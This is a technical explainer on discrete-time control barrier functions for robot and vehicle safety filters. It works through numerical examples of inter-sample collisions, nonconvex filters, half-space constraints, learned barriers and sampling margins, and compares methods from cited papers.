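A set is controlled invariant if every state in it has an action that leads to a state in the set. If every safe state has an action that satisfies the discrete-time condition, the safe set is controlled invariant, whatever the value of γ. The converse holds for γ = 1, where the two statements are identical, but not for smaller values.

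An invariant set need not have a discrete-time barrier function, even if a function of h that must stay strictly below h replaces the fixed loss γh. For example, a robot that moves from any position in front of the wall exactly to the wall in one step never crosses it, so the set is invariant. But h drops to zero at once, so the loss equals h, which the condition forbids. Another continuous function for the same set would not help, because it too would have to be zero at the wall. Ahmadi and colleagues published a theorem for this version of the condition, claiming that a set is invariant if and only if such a barrier function exists. In *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Khajenejad, Cavorsi and colleagues (2021) trace the error to the necessity proof, which they say applies only to states on the boundary.

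Their own definition requires only h(x_{k+1}) ≥ 0. This condition is necessary for invariance because, if some safe state had no action that met it, every action from that state would lead out of the set. They also show that a γ below 1 never permits an action that γ = 1 forbids, and they regard the decay term as a legacy of continuous time. In continuous time, a trajectory has to pass through the boundary to leave the set, so invariance depends on what happens there, and the decay term extends the boundary condition to the interior. A sampled trajectory can jump over the boundary from deep inside the set, so the discrete-time invariance condition has to cover the whole set even without a decay term. *Systematic Design of Discrete-time Control Barrier Functions using Maximal Output Admissible Sets* (Freire and Nicotra, 2023) adopts the same definition for the same reason.

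This is right about invariance, but a decay term also regulates how fast the state may approach the boundary, as Shakhesi, Heemels and Katriniok (2025) point out in *Synthesis of Discrete-time Control Barrier Functions for Polynomial Systems*. A robot that steps exactly to the wall under γ = 1 can hit it if the model is off by a centimetre.

*Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, 2020) proves a converse in which h is not fixed in advance. It concerns systems without a free action, such as a machine under a fixed policy, that stay safe even when small disturbances affect the state. Under mild technical assumptions, every such system has a barrier function, in both discrete and continuous time. The continuous-time proof shows that the set of states the system can reach under the disturbances attracts nearby states when the disturbances are slightly weaker. This implies that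 there is a Lyapunov function V that grows with distance from the set and falls along trajectories outside it, and c − V is a barrier function for a small enough constant c. The result does not cover the robot that steps exactly to the wall, because the slightest disturbance would carry it across.

### Safe samples on either side of an obstacle

The discrete-time condition applies only to the state at the samples. In this example, a robot controls its velocity directly, so dq/dt = v, and a round obstacle of radius 1 metre is centred at the origin, with h = |q|² − 1. The robot is at (−2, 0), the sample period is 0.5 seconds and γ = 0.5. The policy's proposed velocity is v = (8, 0), which is 8 metres per second straight towards the obstacle's centre.

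Half a second later the robot would be at (2, 0), where h is 3, the same as at the start. The condition requires h to be at least 1.5, so the filter leaves the action unchanged. But the robot passes through the obstacle between samples. It enters 0.125 seconds into the step, reaches h = −1 at the centre and leaves 0.375 seconds into the step.

No choice of γ prevents this, since h has not fallen at all between the two samples. For motion straight ahead, the condition permits speeds up to 0.84 metres per second, which leave the robot in front of the obstacle, and speeds from 7.16 upwards, which put it on the far side. If the policy proposes 5 metres per second, the nearest permitted action is the faster one, and the filter speeds the robot up to 7.16. (The gap between the permitted speeds also makes the filter's optimisation problem nonconvex.)

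With α = γ/T = 1 per second, the continuous condition would permit at most 0.75 metres per second here. Because this h is convex and the robot moves in a straight line, that limit keeps the entire path safe. Replacing the continuous condition with the discrete-time one therefore loses safety between samples for this robot and obstacle.

At 50 updates per second, the same robot covers only 16 centimetres per hold, so it cannot jump over a disc 2 metres across. It can still cut across the edge of the disc between two safe samples, but only about 3 millimetres deep.

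Wang and colleagues define discrete-time safety only at the samples, but add that for sampled-data systems one should also consider what happens between them. Some sampled conditions also cover the hold between samples. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) gives one that keeps the continuous-time condition true throughout the hold.

### A mass that has to brake

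A robot whose control input is its velocity can stop at any sample, but a mass controlled only through its acceleration cannot. Let d be the mass's distance from a wall, v its speed towards the wall, and u its acceleration in the same direction, which is negative when it brakes, and let h = d. Whether u appears in the discrete-time condition depends on how the designer computes the next state.

A forward Euler model, the simplest numerical approximation, extends the current rates of change over the whole step:

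d_{k+1} = d_k − Tv_k

v_{k+1} = v_k + Tu_k

The acceleration does not appear in the next distance, only in the one after that. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) defines the relative degree in discrete time as the number of steps before the action appears, so here it is 2. The discrete-time condition on h = d therefore does not restrict u. Khajenejad and colleagues note that Euler models of mechanical systems with inertia share this structure.

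The exact map for a held acceleration is

d_{k+1} = d_k − Tv_k − (T²/2)u_k

Now the action appears after one step, with weight T²/2, so the relative degree is 1. A machine's relative degree thus depends on the model used.

Xu and Alrifaee use a Taylor series to extend this to other systems. They expand the change in h over one step of length T, up to the first derivative that depends on the action. If that is the r-th derivative, its coefficient is T^r/r!, and a margin proportional to T^(r+1) covers the omitted terms.

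The weight T²/2 is tiny. At 50 updates per second it is 0.0002, so braking at 5 metres per second squared changes the next distance by only 1 millimetre. Suppose the mass is 0.01 metres from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second. Without braking, it would be a centimetre past the wall at the next sample. To be safe there, even with γ = 1, it needs a deceleration b with

0.01 − 0.02 + 0.0002b ≥ 0

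which means b ≥ 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity. Few cars can brake at more than 10. One sample earlier, when the mass was 3 centimetres away at the same speed, the condition allowed it to coast, because its next position was still in front of the wall.

A smaller γ makes the filter intervene sooner. The mass can coast until its distance falls below Tv/γ, which is 20 centimetres for γ = 0.1. The filter may then brake jerkily, because the condition, when active, fixes the average speed over the hold at γd/T. A mass that starts the hold faster than this average must therefore finish below it. For example, if the mass is at 18 centimetres and moving at 1 metre per second, and the policy always pushes forwards, the filter decelerates it at 10 metres per second squared, then accelerates it at 1, then decelerates it at about 9 over three successive holds.

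Xu and Alrifaee test their Taylor condition on a point robot that steers past an obstacle at 10 metres per second, and the robot stays safe. However, they let it accelerate at up to 1,000 metres per second squared, about 100 times gravity, so the test is little evidence of how well the condition would work on machines with ordinary braking limits.

### High-order barriers

A high-order discrete-time barrier deals with the missing action through a chain of functions. It starts from ψ_0 = h and defines

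ψ_i(x_k) = ψ_{i−1}(x_{k+1}) − (1−γ_i)ψ_{i−1}(x_k)

until the action appears, which happens at i = m if the relative degree is m. Each γ_i lies between 0 and 1, as before. The filter keeps ψ_m at or above zero. That is the discrete-time condition for ψ_{m−1}, so ψ_{m−1} also stays at or above zero if it starts there, and the same argument continues down the chain to h.

For the Euler model of the mass, the chain is

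ψ_1 = γ_1d − Tv

ψ_2 = γ_1γ_2d − (γ_1 + γ_2)Tv − T²u

Keeping ψ_1 at or above zero limits the speed to γ_1d/T. With T = 0.02 seconds and both rates at 0.1, a mass 20 centimetres from the wall at 1 metre per second is at this limit. It must brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the required braking decreases smoothly as it slows. The mass 1 centimetre away at 1 metre per second violates the speed limit from the start, so the guarantee does not cover it.

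The high-order method adds a decay rate for every order, and Xu and Alrifaee developed their Taylor condition partly to avoid tuning several of them. According to *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025), when constraints have different relative degrees, a designer must handle each one separately, and finding a set in which all of them can be satisfied forever is no longer straightforward. Xiong, Zhai and colleagues cover an adaptive version alongside the high-order one in *Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*.

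The chain limits speed but not braking. With the same rates, a mass 2 metres from the wall may travel at 10 metres per second, and the condition on ψ_2 then requires a deceleration of 50 metres per second squared.

### Putting the brakes into h

If the brakes can deliver a deceleration of at most a, the mass needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. The set d ≥ 0 includes states with less room than that, from which no action avoids the wall. The set is therefore not controlled invariant, so h = d cannot be a discrete-time barrier function for any γ. Freire and Nicotra call such a function a "candidate", meaning that it is nonnegative in the states that currently meet the constraint but may be impossible to keep nonnegative. Shakhesi and colleagues observe that earlier work on discrete-time barriers relied on candidates, which may guarantee neither safety nor a feasible filter when actions are limited.

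For the mass, the remedy is

h = d − v²/(2a)

Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so h stays constant while the mass moves forward. Full braking therefore satisfies the discrete-time condition for every γ. With a = 5 metres per second squared, a mass moving at 1 metre per second has to start braking at least 10 centimetres from the wall. At that speed, a mass 1 centimetre from the wall has h = −0.09 and is outside the safe set, even though it has not yet hit the wall.

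Freire and Nicotra give a procedure that finds such functions for more complicated machines. It starts with a controller that steers the machine to a chosen resting point r. For each pair of a state and a resting point, the designer determines whether running this controller forever from that state, with r fixed, would violate a limit on the state or the action. The pairs that never lead to a violation form the maximal output admissible set. The new safe set contains every state that appears in at least one of these pairs. It is controlled invariant because the controller's first action leads to a state that also forms such a pair with the same resting point. Any continuous h that is nonnegative exactly on this set is a barrier function for it.

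For linear dynamics and linear limits, a slightly smaller version of the set has flat sides, and the filter is a quadratic program. Freire and Nicotra test this filter on a mass that must stay within 1 metre of the origin, with accelerations up to 1.5 metres per second squared, a sample period of 0.1 seconds and a nominal controller that aims for 1.1 metres. They compare it with a filter that uses the exponential condition, trying two candidates that combine position and speed. They had to lower γ to 0.42 to keep that second filter feasible, and it could still fail from other starting states. The constructed barrier performed better than the exponential condition and came close to a controller that plans ahead, with an average solving time of 1.4 milliseconds against the planning controller's 2.7. But they model the mass with an Euler approximation, so at full acceleration its real position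 would differ from the predicted one by 7.5 millimetres after one sample period.

The admissible set is hard to compute for nonlinear machines. When the dynamics are polynomial, Shakhesi and colleagues instead search for a polynomial h together with a policy that respects the action limits. For reinforcement learning, Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, develop separate barrier functions for the two kinds of vehicle, so that an override can correct an agent while it explores at random.

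## Why the discrete-time condition is nonconvex in the action, and how it is solved

The continuous condition is linear in the action for every h, because the action enters it only through the product L_g h(x)u. The discrete-time condition contains no derivative. If F(x, u) is the next sampled state, the filter has to solve

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to h(F(x, u)) ≥ (1−γ)h(x)

and the action now sits inside h. The allowed actions form a convex set if h(F(x, u)) is concave in u. This is the case when h is concave and F is affine in u, meaning linear plus a constant. At γ = 1 only the shape of the safe set matters: if F is affine and the safe set is convex, so is the set of allowed actions.

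Obstacle avoidance fails both tests because the space around an obstacle is not convex. Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025) note in *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* that several earlier papers assume concavity, although many ordinary collision-avoidance problems violate this assumption. General-purpose solvers for nonconvex problems take longer than convex solvers and give few guarantees of finding the best action.

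### A hole in the set of allowed velocities

Take again the robot at (−2, 0) that sets its own velocity v, with a round obstacle of radius 1 metre at the origin, h = |q|² − 1, T = 0.5 seconds and γ = 0.5. Here h is 3, so the next position must satisfy |q + 0.5v|² ≥ 2.5. Written in terms of the velocity, this is

|v − (4, 0)|² ≥ 10

The forbidden velocities fill a disc with centre (4, 0) and radius √10, about 3.16 metres per second. The centre is the velocity that would put the robot in the middle of the obstacle at the next sample.

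To correct a forbidden velocity, the filter moves it straight outwards from the centre of this disc to the edge. Near the centre, small differences in the nominal velocity lead to very different results:

| Nominal velocity (m/s) | Filtered velocity (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (3.9, 0) | (0.84, 0) | stays in front of the obstacle |
| (4.1, 0) | (7.16, 0) | passes through it between samples |
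| (4, 0.1) | (4, 3.16) | passes on the left |
| (4, −0.1) | (4, −3.16) | passes on the right |

At exactly (4, 0), every velocity on the edge is equally near, and the answer depends on the solver.

A speed limit removes some of these options, but the problem remains. A robot limited to 5 metres per second can no longer jump to the far side. But a nominal velocity of (4.9, 0) now has two equally close corrections, (3.875, 3.16) and (3.875, −3.16), one on each side of the obstacle.

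Without a speed limit, any filter can avoid jumps only by changing some velocities that were already allowed. This follows from the no-retraction theorem of topology, which states that no continuous function can send every point of a disc to its edge while leaving each point on the edge where it is.

Linearising the condition around v = 0 gives a filter of this second kind. The linearisation replaces h(q + Tv) with h(q) + 2Tq·v, which gives the same limit as the continuous condition, v_x ≤ 0.75. That limit keeps the whole path safe, but the filter replaces (4, 3.2), a velocity that would take the robot safely around the obstacle, with (0.75, 3.2).

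The delay is short in this case. At the next sample the robot is at (−1.625, 1.6), where the linearised constraint accepts (4, 3.2) unchanged. But if the policy keeps proposing (4, 0), the filter only slows the robot down, so it slowly approaches the obstacle and never goes around it.

If the robot has to stay inside the disc instead, h = 1 − |q|² is concave. At (0.8, 0), with the same T and γ, the allowed velocities fill a disc with centre (−1.6, 0) and radius 1.81. Because this set is closed and convex, each nominal velocity has exactly one nearest allowed velocity, so there are no ties. The nearest allowed velocity also changes by no more than the nominal velocity does, so it doesn't jump when the nominal velocity changes slightly.

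Linearising is unsafe here, however, because it ignores how much curvature reduces h. The exact problem is easy to solve for this set but hard for the other one, where linearising is safe.

### Learning through a filter that jumps

Some learning systems treat the filter as the last layer of the policy network. They improve the policy by computing how the reward changes with the filtered action and how the filtered action changes with the nominal action.

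With a half-space constraint a·u ≥ b, the filtered action equals the nominal action while the filter is inactive. While the filter is active, changes in the nominal action along a have no effect, and changes perpendicular to a pass through in full. The derivative of the filtered action with respect to the nominal action therefore changes abruptly when the filter switches on, but the filtered action doesn't jump.

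The derivative can be badly misleading around the obstacle. Suppose the policy proposes (4, 0.1), the filter changes this to (4, 3.16), and passing on the right would earn more reward. Lowering the second component by 0.2 would switch sides, but the derivative with respect to that component is zero because the filter moves the velocity to the same point on the edge until that component reaches zero. The derivative with respect to the first component is about 32, so the learner receives a very large signal about forward speed but none about which side to pass on.

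The derivative does not exist at a tie. A solver that searches only near its starting point may also return different answers to the same problem, each with its own derivative.

A learner can avoid differentiating through the filter by treating it as part of the environment and estimating from sampled actions which proposals do well. Jumps in the filter's output make these estimates noisier, because two almost identical proposals can send the robot to opposite sides of the obstacle.

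### Affine and quadratic barriers

The simplest way to keep the problem convex is to choose an affine barrier function, h(x) = p·x + b, whose boundary is flat. If the discrete dynamics are also affine in the action, F(x, u) = f_d(x) + g_d(x)u, the condition is

p·g_d(x)u ≥ (1−γ)h(x) − p·f_d(x) − b

Everything except u is known at the current state, so the allowed actions form a half-space and the continuous filter's closed formula applies. For the robot and the wall, this gives the same speed limit as the continuous condition with α = γ/T.

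Several flat boundaries can keep the state inside a polygon, as in the polygon filters of Brunke and colleagues, but keeping it outside one is harder. A quadratic program requires all its constraints to hold at once, but a robot is outside a square if it is beyond any one of the four sides.

The condition can also be nonconvex when F isn't affine in the action. A forward Euler step is affine in the action whenever the continuous dynamics are control-affine, but the exact map often isn't. If a vehicle turns at a constant rate during the hold, for example, its final position depends on the sine and cosine of that rate, so even a flat wall can produce a nonconvex condition.

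Curved safe sets are possible if the dynamics are linear. Agrawal and Sreenath kept their problem convex by combining linear dynamics with quadratic barrier functions, according to Usevitch and colleagues. Let x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k and h(x) = c − xᵀPx, where xᵀPx is never negative. Then the condition is

(Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu) ≤ c − (1−γ)h(x)

which restricts u to a solid ellipse, or to an interval if there is only one action. For the mass at rest on the edge of its ellipse, this is the interval from 0 to about 0.5 that the continuous condition failed to enforce. The filter becomes a quadratically constrained quadratic program. It is still convex, but it usually takes more work than a program with linear constraints and has no simple formula.

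For a quadratic obstacle the inequality reverses, so the ellipse contains the forbidden actions. A single obstacle can still be handled, as the formula for the round obstacle shows. With several obstacles and limits on the action, the allowed set can break into separate pieces, and a local search may converge in the wrong piece.

### Choosing the integration method to preserve convexity

For nonlinear machines, Taylor and colleagues obtain convexity from the Runge–Kutta methods they use to predict the next state. These methods estimate the motion over a hold by evaluating the dynamics at one or more intermediate states, called stages, and averaging the results. With a single stage, this is the forward Euler method.

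Their theorem covers machines whose state forms a chain of N blocks. Each block is the rate of change of the one before it, and the action enters only the last:

dζ_i/dt = ζ_{i+1} for i < N, and dζ_N/dt = f_N(x) + g_N(x)u

A robot arm with a motor at every joint has N = 2, with angles in the first block and angular velocities in the second. Suppose that h depends only on the first j blocks and is concave in the last of these, ζ_j. If the Runge–Kutta method has

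p = N − j + 1

stages, then h(F(x, u)) is concave in u and the allowed actions form a convex set.

The first stage evaluates the dynamics at the current state, so the action enters the last block linearly. Each further stage carries the action's effect one block earlier in the chain. After p stages, only the linear contribution from the first stage has reached block j. Later stages evaluate f_N and g_N at states that already depend on the action, so their contributions may be nonlinear, but they reach only blocks after j, on which h does not depend. The blocks before j do not depend on the action. h is therefore concave in the action, because it is a concave function of blocks that are affine in the action.

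For a pendulum with angle θ from upright, angular velocity ω and torque u, in units that make the greatest torque from gravity 1, the dynamics are

dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = sin θ + u

If the angle must stay within 1 radian of upright, h = 1 − θ² depends only on the first block, so the theorem calls for two stages. The midpoint method has two, and it predicts the next angle as

θ + Tω + (T²/2)(sin θ + u)

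which is affine in the torque. With one stage the torque would not appear in the next angle. With the usual four-stage method, it would also appear inside a sine. If h depends on the angular velocity as well, as it does for an ellipse in the plane of angle and velocity, one stage is enough.

The method's prediction can be only as accurate as convexity allows, because a more accurate one can make the filter harder to solve. Taylor and colleagues accept the prediction error because they aim for practical safety at the samples. The theorem also excludes most obstacles, because their h is not concave in position.

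The filter was tested on single and double pendulums with a motor at every joint, in ten-second simulations from hundreds of starting states. Sample periods ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds for the single pendulum and from 0.01 to 0.1 seconds for the double pendulum. The maximum distance outside the safe set shrank once the sample period was short enough.

Their filter places no limit on torque, which helps it a great deal. Some of the single pendulum's starting states lie at the edge of the safe set with an outward velocity of 5 radians per second. With a sample period of 0.05 seconds, the torque's coefficient in the next angle is only T²/2 = 0.00125, so keeping such a pendulum within 1 radian takes about 200 times the greatest torque gravity exerts on it.

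Khajenejad and colleagues also rely on the action affecting only part of the state in one step. Their "partially affine" barrier functions keep the problem convex for discrete-time dynamics that separate into suitable parts.

### Half-spaces that move with the robot

Around an obstacle, the allowed set is not convex under any of these methods, but the filter can restrict itself to a convex piece of it. Peng, Paredes and colleagues (2024) do this for a walking robot in *Real-Time Safe Bipedal Robot Navigation using Linear Discrete Control Barrier Functions*. At each sample, their planner finds the point c on a convex obstacle that is nearest to the robot. It draws the line through c at right angles to the direction from c to the robot, and the robot must stay on its own side of that line. With η as the unit vector from c towards the robot and d as the distance between them, the condition on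 the next position q_{k+1} is

η·(q_{k+1} − c) ≥ (1−γ)d

If the position is affine in the action, this constraint is linear. The line moves at every sample, so the usual induction needs one more step. A convex obstacle lies entirely behind the line, so the robot's new distance from the obstacle is at least its distance from the old line. Its distance from the old line is at least (1−γ)d, so the bound carries over to the next sample, where the planner draws a new line.

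For the robot at (−2, 0), the nearest point is (−1, 0) and the constraint is v_x ≤ 1. It rejects the 8 metres per second that the exact condition allowed, which would have taken the robot through the obstacle. If both samples are on the safe side of the line, so is the straight path between them. For a robot that moves in straight lines, the half-space therefore gives inter-sample safety as well as convexity. (A walking robot's centre of mass follows a curve during each step, so the argument does not cover it.)

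Peng and colleagues simulated Digit, a humanoid robot from Agility Robotics, among eight polygonal obstacles. The action is the position of the next footstep, each step takes 0.4 seconds, and the planner plans three steps ahead. The limits on speed and leg reach depend on sines and cosines of the robot's heading, so the planner fixes the turning rates in advance and optimises only the foot positions. The resulting problem is a quadratic program, which the planner solves 20 times per second.

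Digit reached a goal 10 metres away along each axis without falling, taking an average of 75 steps and about 31 seconds over two environments. Because it always turned to face the goal, it got past obstacles by sidestepping slowly. When a separate path planner supplied intermediate goals, it took 62 steps and 26 seconds. A half-space filter keeps the robot from hitting an obstacle but does not find a route around it, so another component has to supply one.

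Usevitch and colleagues build similar half-spaces within a more general framework. A matrix barrier replaces the number h(x) with a symmetric matrix H(x), and a state is safe if H(x) has no negative eigenvalue. The discrete-time condition requires the matrix

H(x_{k+1}) − (1−γ)H(x_k)

to have no negative eigenvalue either. The smallest eigenvalue of H then obeys the same lower bound as h did. A diagonal matrix simply collects several ordinary barrier functions, while a full matrix can describe safe sets that are awkward to express with a single number. The framework can also require only some of the eigenvalues to be nonnegative, which covers rules such as "stay beyond at least one of these sides".

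The matrix form does not remove the nonconvexity, because H still has to be concave in a corresponding sense for the condition to be convex. For obstacles, Usevitch and colleagues therefore solve two convex problems in sequence. The first finds the nearest point on each obstacle. The second is a quadratic program with one half-space constraint per obstacle, set back from the surface by a buffer distance. If an obstacle isn't convex, the designer has to cover it with convex pieces.

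If the robot is inside an obstacle, the nearest point is the robot's own position, so it gives no direction. The method then uses the direction in which the depth inside the obstacle falls fastest. Computing this depth is practical only for certain shapes, such as polygons and intersections of ellipses.

They compared the method with nonconvex solvers in two simulations. In one, a point robot with controllable acceleration steered around a circle, an ellipse, a pentagon and a rounded shape defined by a matrix inequality. The other used a bicopter, an aircraft with two rotors that moves in a vertical plane, and a single round obstacle. The average solving times per step on a laptop were:

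| Filter | Four obstacles, T = 10 ms | Bicopter, T = 5 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces, including nearest points | 60 ms | 0.005 ms |
| Nonconvex, local solver | not tested | 0.031 ms |
| Nonconvex, global solver | 2,543 ms | 941 ms |

With four obstacles, the half-space filter was about 42 times as fast as the global solver and produced a very similar path. But it still took 60 milliseconds, six times the sample period, so this implementation could not have controlled a real robot at that sampling rate. The quadratic program took only about 1 millisecond, and finding the nearest points took the rest. The nearest point on a circle can be calculated with a formula, which is one reason the bicopter's filter is so much faster.

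The bicopter's filter corrected the commanded acceleration, but its model left out the tilting the aircraft must do before it can accelerate sideways. With all three solvers, the aircraft entered the 20-centimetre buffer around the obstacle and the problem became infeasible, meaning that no action satisfied the constraints.

The local nonconvex solver then failed to bring the aircraft back out, and the aircraft entered the obstacle. The half-space filter and the global solver both recovered. Part of the difference may come from what each program does after a failure. The local and half-space solvers return an action even if it breaks the constraints. The global solver returns none, so the program relaxes the constraints and tries again, and if this also fails, it applies the nominal action. A real controller needs a deliberately chosen fallback, because the hold begins whether or not the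 solver has found a safe action.

### Learning a constraint on the state and action

A half-space at the nearest point is often more restrictive than necessary. At (−2, 0), the constraint v_y ≥ 3.16 would also exclude the whole disc of forbidden velocities while letting the robot pass on the left with a forward speed of 4 metres per second. The best half-space depends on where the robot is going and which other obstacles are nearby, so a designer might train a network to choose it.

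A barrier on state and action together is a function B(x, u) that rates an action in a given state without passing it through the dynamics. To keep the filter a quadratic program, the designer makes B affine in the action:

B(x, u) = c(x) + d(x)·u

The network outputs the number c(x) and the vector d(x), and both may depend on the state in any way. At run time the state is fixed, so requiring B(x, u) ≥ (1−γ)h(x) restricts u to a single half-space, however complicated h and F are.

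The test keeps the system safe at the sample times if B never exceeds h(F(x, u)) for any safe state and available action, because every action that passes then also satisfies the discrete-time condition. Each safe state must also have at least one action that passes. Training can encourage both properties at the states it samples, but proving that they hold everywhere is a separate and harder problem.

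Small errors in B have a limited effect, provided the filter always finds an action. If B exceeds h(F(x, u)) by at most ε, the filter guarantees only

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1−γ)h(x_k) − ε

and h may sink to −ε/γ. With γ = 0.1, the possible breach is ten times the error of the network, so a cautious decay rate makes the filter more sensitive to mistakes in B. The bound also requires the error limit to hold in the unsafe states that the robot may enter.

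The affine form restricts actions to a half-space, which excludes part of the allowed set. Without it, the filter has to search for a good action through a nonlinear network. Squires and colleagues use one such method, the Unrolling Safety Layer, as a baseline. It uses a network to predict the future cost of safety violations and adjusts each action by gradient descent until the prediction falls below a threshold. In their aircraft simulation, the layer became active after two million training steps. Performance then fell, and safety did not improve. Because the network estimates a cost and is not a barrier function, this result is weak evidence about barriers on state and action that meet the conditions above.

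### Overrides that check an action instead of optimising it

Checking whether a given action satisfies the discrete-time condition takes little computation, even though finding the nearest safe action may be intractable. If the filter also has one action that always passes the check, it never needs to solve a nonconvex problem.

Squires and colleagues use this idea to build overrides for machines whose dynamics are nonlinear in the action. They work in discrete time partly because an earlier fixed-wing simulation based on the continuous condition had to run at 200 updates per second to avoid collisions, and short time steps make learning harder. Their aircraft makes 10 decisions per second.

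The aircraft's actions are thrust, bank angle and load factor (the ratio of lift to weight). The load factor multiplies the sine and cosine of the bank angle, and drag depends on the load factor squared, so the next state isn't affine in the action. The aircraft must keep its speed between 15 and 20 metres per second, its pitch within set limits and its altitude above 400 metres.

The known safe action levels the wings, sets the thrust to hold the current speed and raises the nose. The barrier function is the smallest of five quantities. Four measure how far the speed and pitch are from their limits. The fifth is the altitude above the floor, minus an allowance for the height the aircraft loses while pulling out of a descent. At 20 metres per second and a descent angle of 10 degrees, the allowance is about 1.2 metres. Squires and colleagues prove that the safe action satisfies the discrete-time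 condition for all five quantities at once, which is necessary because the aircraft can apply only one action at a time.

For the car, the safe action is to brake and steer parallel to the road. Part of the barrier function is computed by simulating this manoeuvre until the car is parallel to the road or has stopped, and recording how close the car comes to the edge of its lane. The simulation takes up to 33 steps over the range examined. Another part keeps enough distance to stop behind the car ahead, assuming that the other cars stay in their lanes and do not reverse.

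They compare three overrides, all of which leave the nominal action alone if it passes the check:

- **Single** applies the known safe action.
- **Line** searches along the straight line between the nominal action and the safe one for the nearest action that passes.
- **Lagrangian** trains a second network to propose a safe action close to the nominal one, then uses line searches to correct or improve its proposal.

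For the robot at (−2, 0), with stopping as the known safe action, the line search changes a nominal velocity of (5, 0) to (0.84, 0). This avoids the exact filter's jump to 7.16 metres per second, but both methods accept a nominal velocity of (8, 0).

In the flying task, the aircraft had to pass five waypoints, some of which it could not reach without leaving its safe limits. Squires and colleagues compared the overrides with one reinforcement learning method that ignored safety and four that tried to limit violations. All five baselines had at least 10,000 unsafe episodes during training, while the overrides had none. The method that ignored safety earned the most reward, but the Lagrangian override came close and beat all four safety-aware baselines. Two of those four had almost no violations by the end of training but never learned the task.

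The driving task involved two lanes, slower traffic and a target speed of 70 miles per hour. The overrides again had no violations. Among the baselines, the method that ignored safety had the fewest unsafe episodes, because a crash ended the episode and prevented any further reward. Several safety-aware methods appear to have learned to crash early, because a crash brought a single penalty while continuing to drive too close to another car would have brought one at every step.

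These comparisons are tilted towards the overrides, because their designers knew the equations of motion and had derived a safe manoeuvre by hand, while the baselines had to learn the limits by violating them. The theorem also predicts no violations whenever the simulator follows the same discrete-time equations as the filter. Their absence therefore confirms that the implementation works, but does not show how the overrides would perform on an aircraft whose motion differs from the model.

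Comparing the three overrides is more informative because they share the same model and barrier function. In the flying task, the single override earned nearly as much reward as the Lagrangian one, even though its corrections were much larger. It also intervened least often. Squires and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to avoid actions that would trigger such large corrections. In the driving task, the Lagrangian override earned more reward than the single one, which still matched the best baseline.

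Training epochs are also faster with the simpler override. For the aircraft, an epoch took 19.9 seconds with the single override and 34.5 seconds with the Lagrangian one. For the car, the times were 25.5 and 77.1 seconds. Most of the extra time went into repeatedly checking the constraint. The second network also keeps changing during training, so the environment's response to the same action changes while the policy is learning.

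Finding the nearest safe action may therefore matter less than the optimisation problem implies when a policy trains with its filter in place. It probably matters more when the filter is added after training, because the policy has had no chance to adapt to large corrections.

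## Margins that keep the state safe between samples

To cover the whole hold without making the problem nonconvex, a filter can keep the continuous condition and tighten it by enough to allow for whatever may change before the next sample:

L_f h(x_k) + L_g h(x_k)u_k ≥ −α(h(x_k)) + ν(T, x_k)

The filter still checks this inequality only at the samples. Breeden and colleagues call the extra term ν the controller margin. It may depend on the sample period and the state but not on the action, so the permitted actions still form a half-space. A global margin has one value for the whole safe set, while the controller recalculates a local margin at every sample.

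A larger ν forces the filter to make larger corrections, possibly larger than the motors can deliver. It also widens the layer of safe states near the boundary that the filter may keep the machine out of. The margin makes the right-hand side reach zero while h is still positive, and any closer to the boundary the condition requires h to rise, whereas without a margin h could fall to zero. The layer ends at the physical margin, which is the greatest h at which the right-hand side is zero. For a linear decay rate and a global margin, the physical margin is ν/α.

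### Keeping the continuous condition true during the hold

Shaw Cortez, Oetomo and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Mechanical Systems*, derived such a margin for a robotic hand that turns an object in its grip. The fingers must not slip, over-extend or roll so far that the object leaves the fingertips. Joint limits have relative degree 2, so the filter constrains dh/dt + α(h) instead of h. The argument for the margin is the same for both quantities but shorter for h.

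Write c for the quantity that the continuous proof needs to keep at or above zero:

c(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x))

The filter ensures that c is at least ν at the sample. If c cannot fall by more than ν during the hold, the continuous condition is true at every moment and the original proof applies.

How far c can fall depends on how steeply it changes with the state and how far the state moves. Let l_f, l_g and l_α be the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, L_g h and α(h), and let u_max be the size of the largest action. Then c changes by at most l₁ times the distance the state has moved, where

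l₁ = l_f + l_g u_max + l_α

For the distance, Shaw Cortez and colleagues use a standard theorem on how quickly two solutions of a differential equation can separate. With Δ as the greatest speed of the state and l₂ = l_f + l_g u_max, Breeden and colleagues write the resulting exponential margin as

ν = (l₁Δ/l₂)(e^(l₂T) − 1)

The exponential is unnecessary. In a later published version of their paper, Breeden and colleagues explain that the theorem treats the sampled state x_k as if it were moving too, although it is a fixed point. A state whose speed never exceeds Δ cannot be further than TΔ from where it was at the sample. This gives the linear margin

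ν = l₁TΔ

It is always smaller than the exponential one, because e^z − 1 is greater than z for every positive z. (For the same reason, the exponential margin is valid with any positive l₂. Shaw Cortez and colleagues combine the constants in the exponent slightly differently, and this does no harm.)

Both margins multiply worst cases that may never occur together, such as the highest speed and the steepest change in every term. The reachable-set margin avoids this by taking the greatest possible fall in c directly:

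ν(T, x_k) = the largest value of c(x_k, u) − c(z, u)

Here z ranges over every state the machine can reach from x_k in one hold, and u over every available action. Breeden and colleagues adapted the idea from *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020), which built on *Realizable Set Invariance Conditions for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gurriet, Nilsson and colleagues, 2019). Checking only the states the chosen action leads to would be less cautious, but the margin would then depend on the action, and Singletary and colleagues point out that the constraint would no longer be affine.

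### A margin from the second derivative

The three margins above keep the continuous condition true throughout the hold, which is more than safety requires. Breeden and colleagues derive a smaller margin by requiring only that h stay at or above zero.

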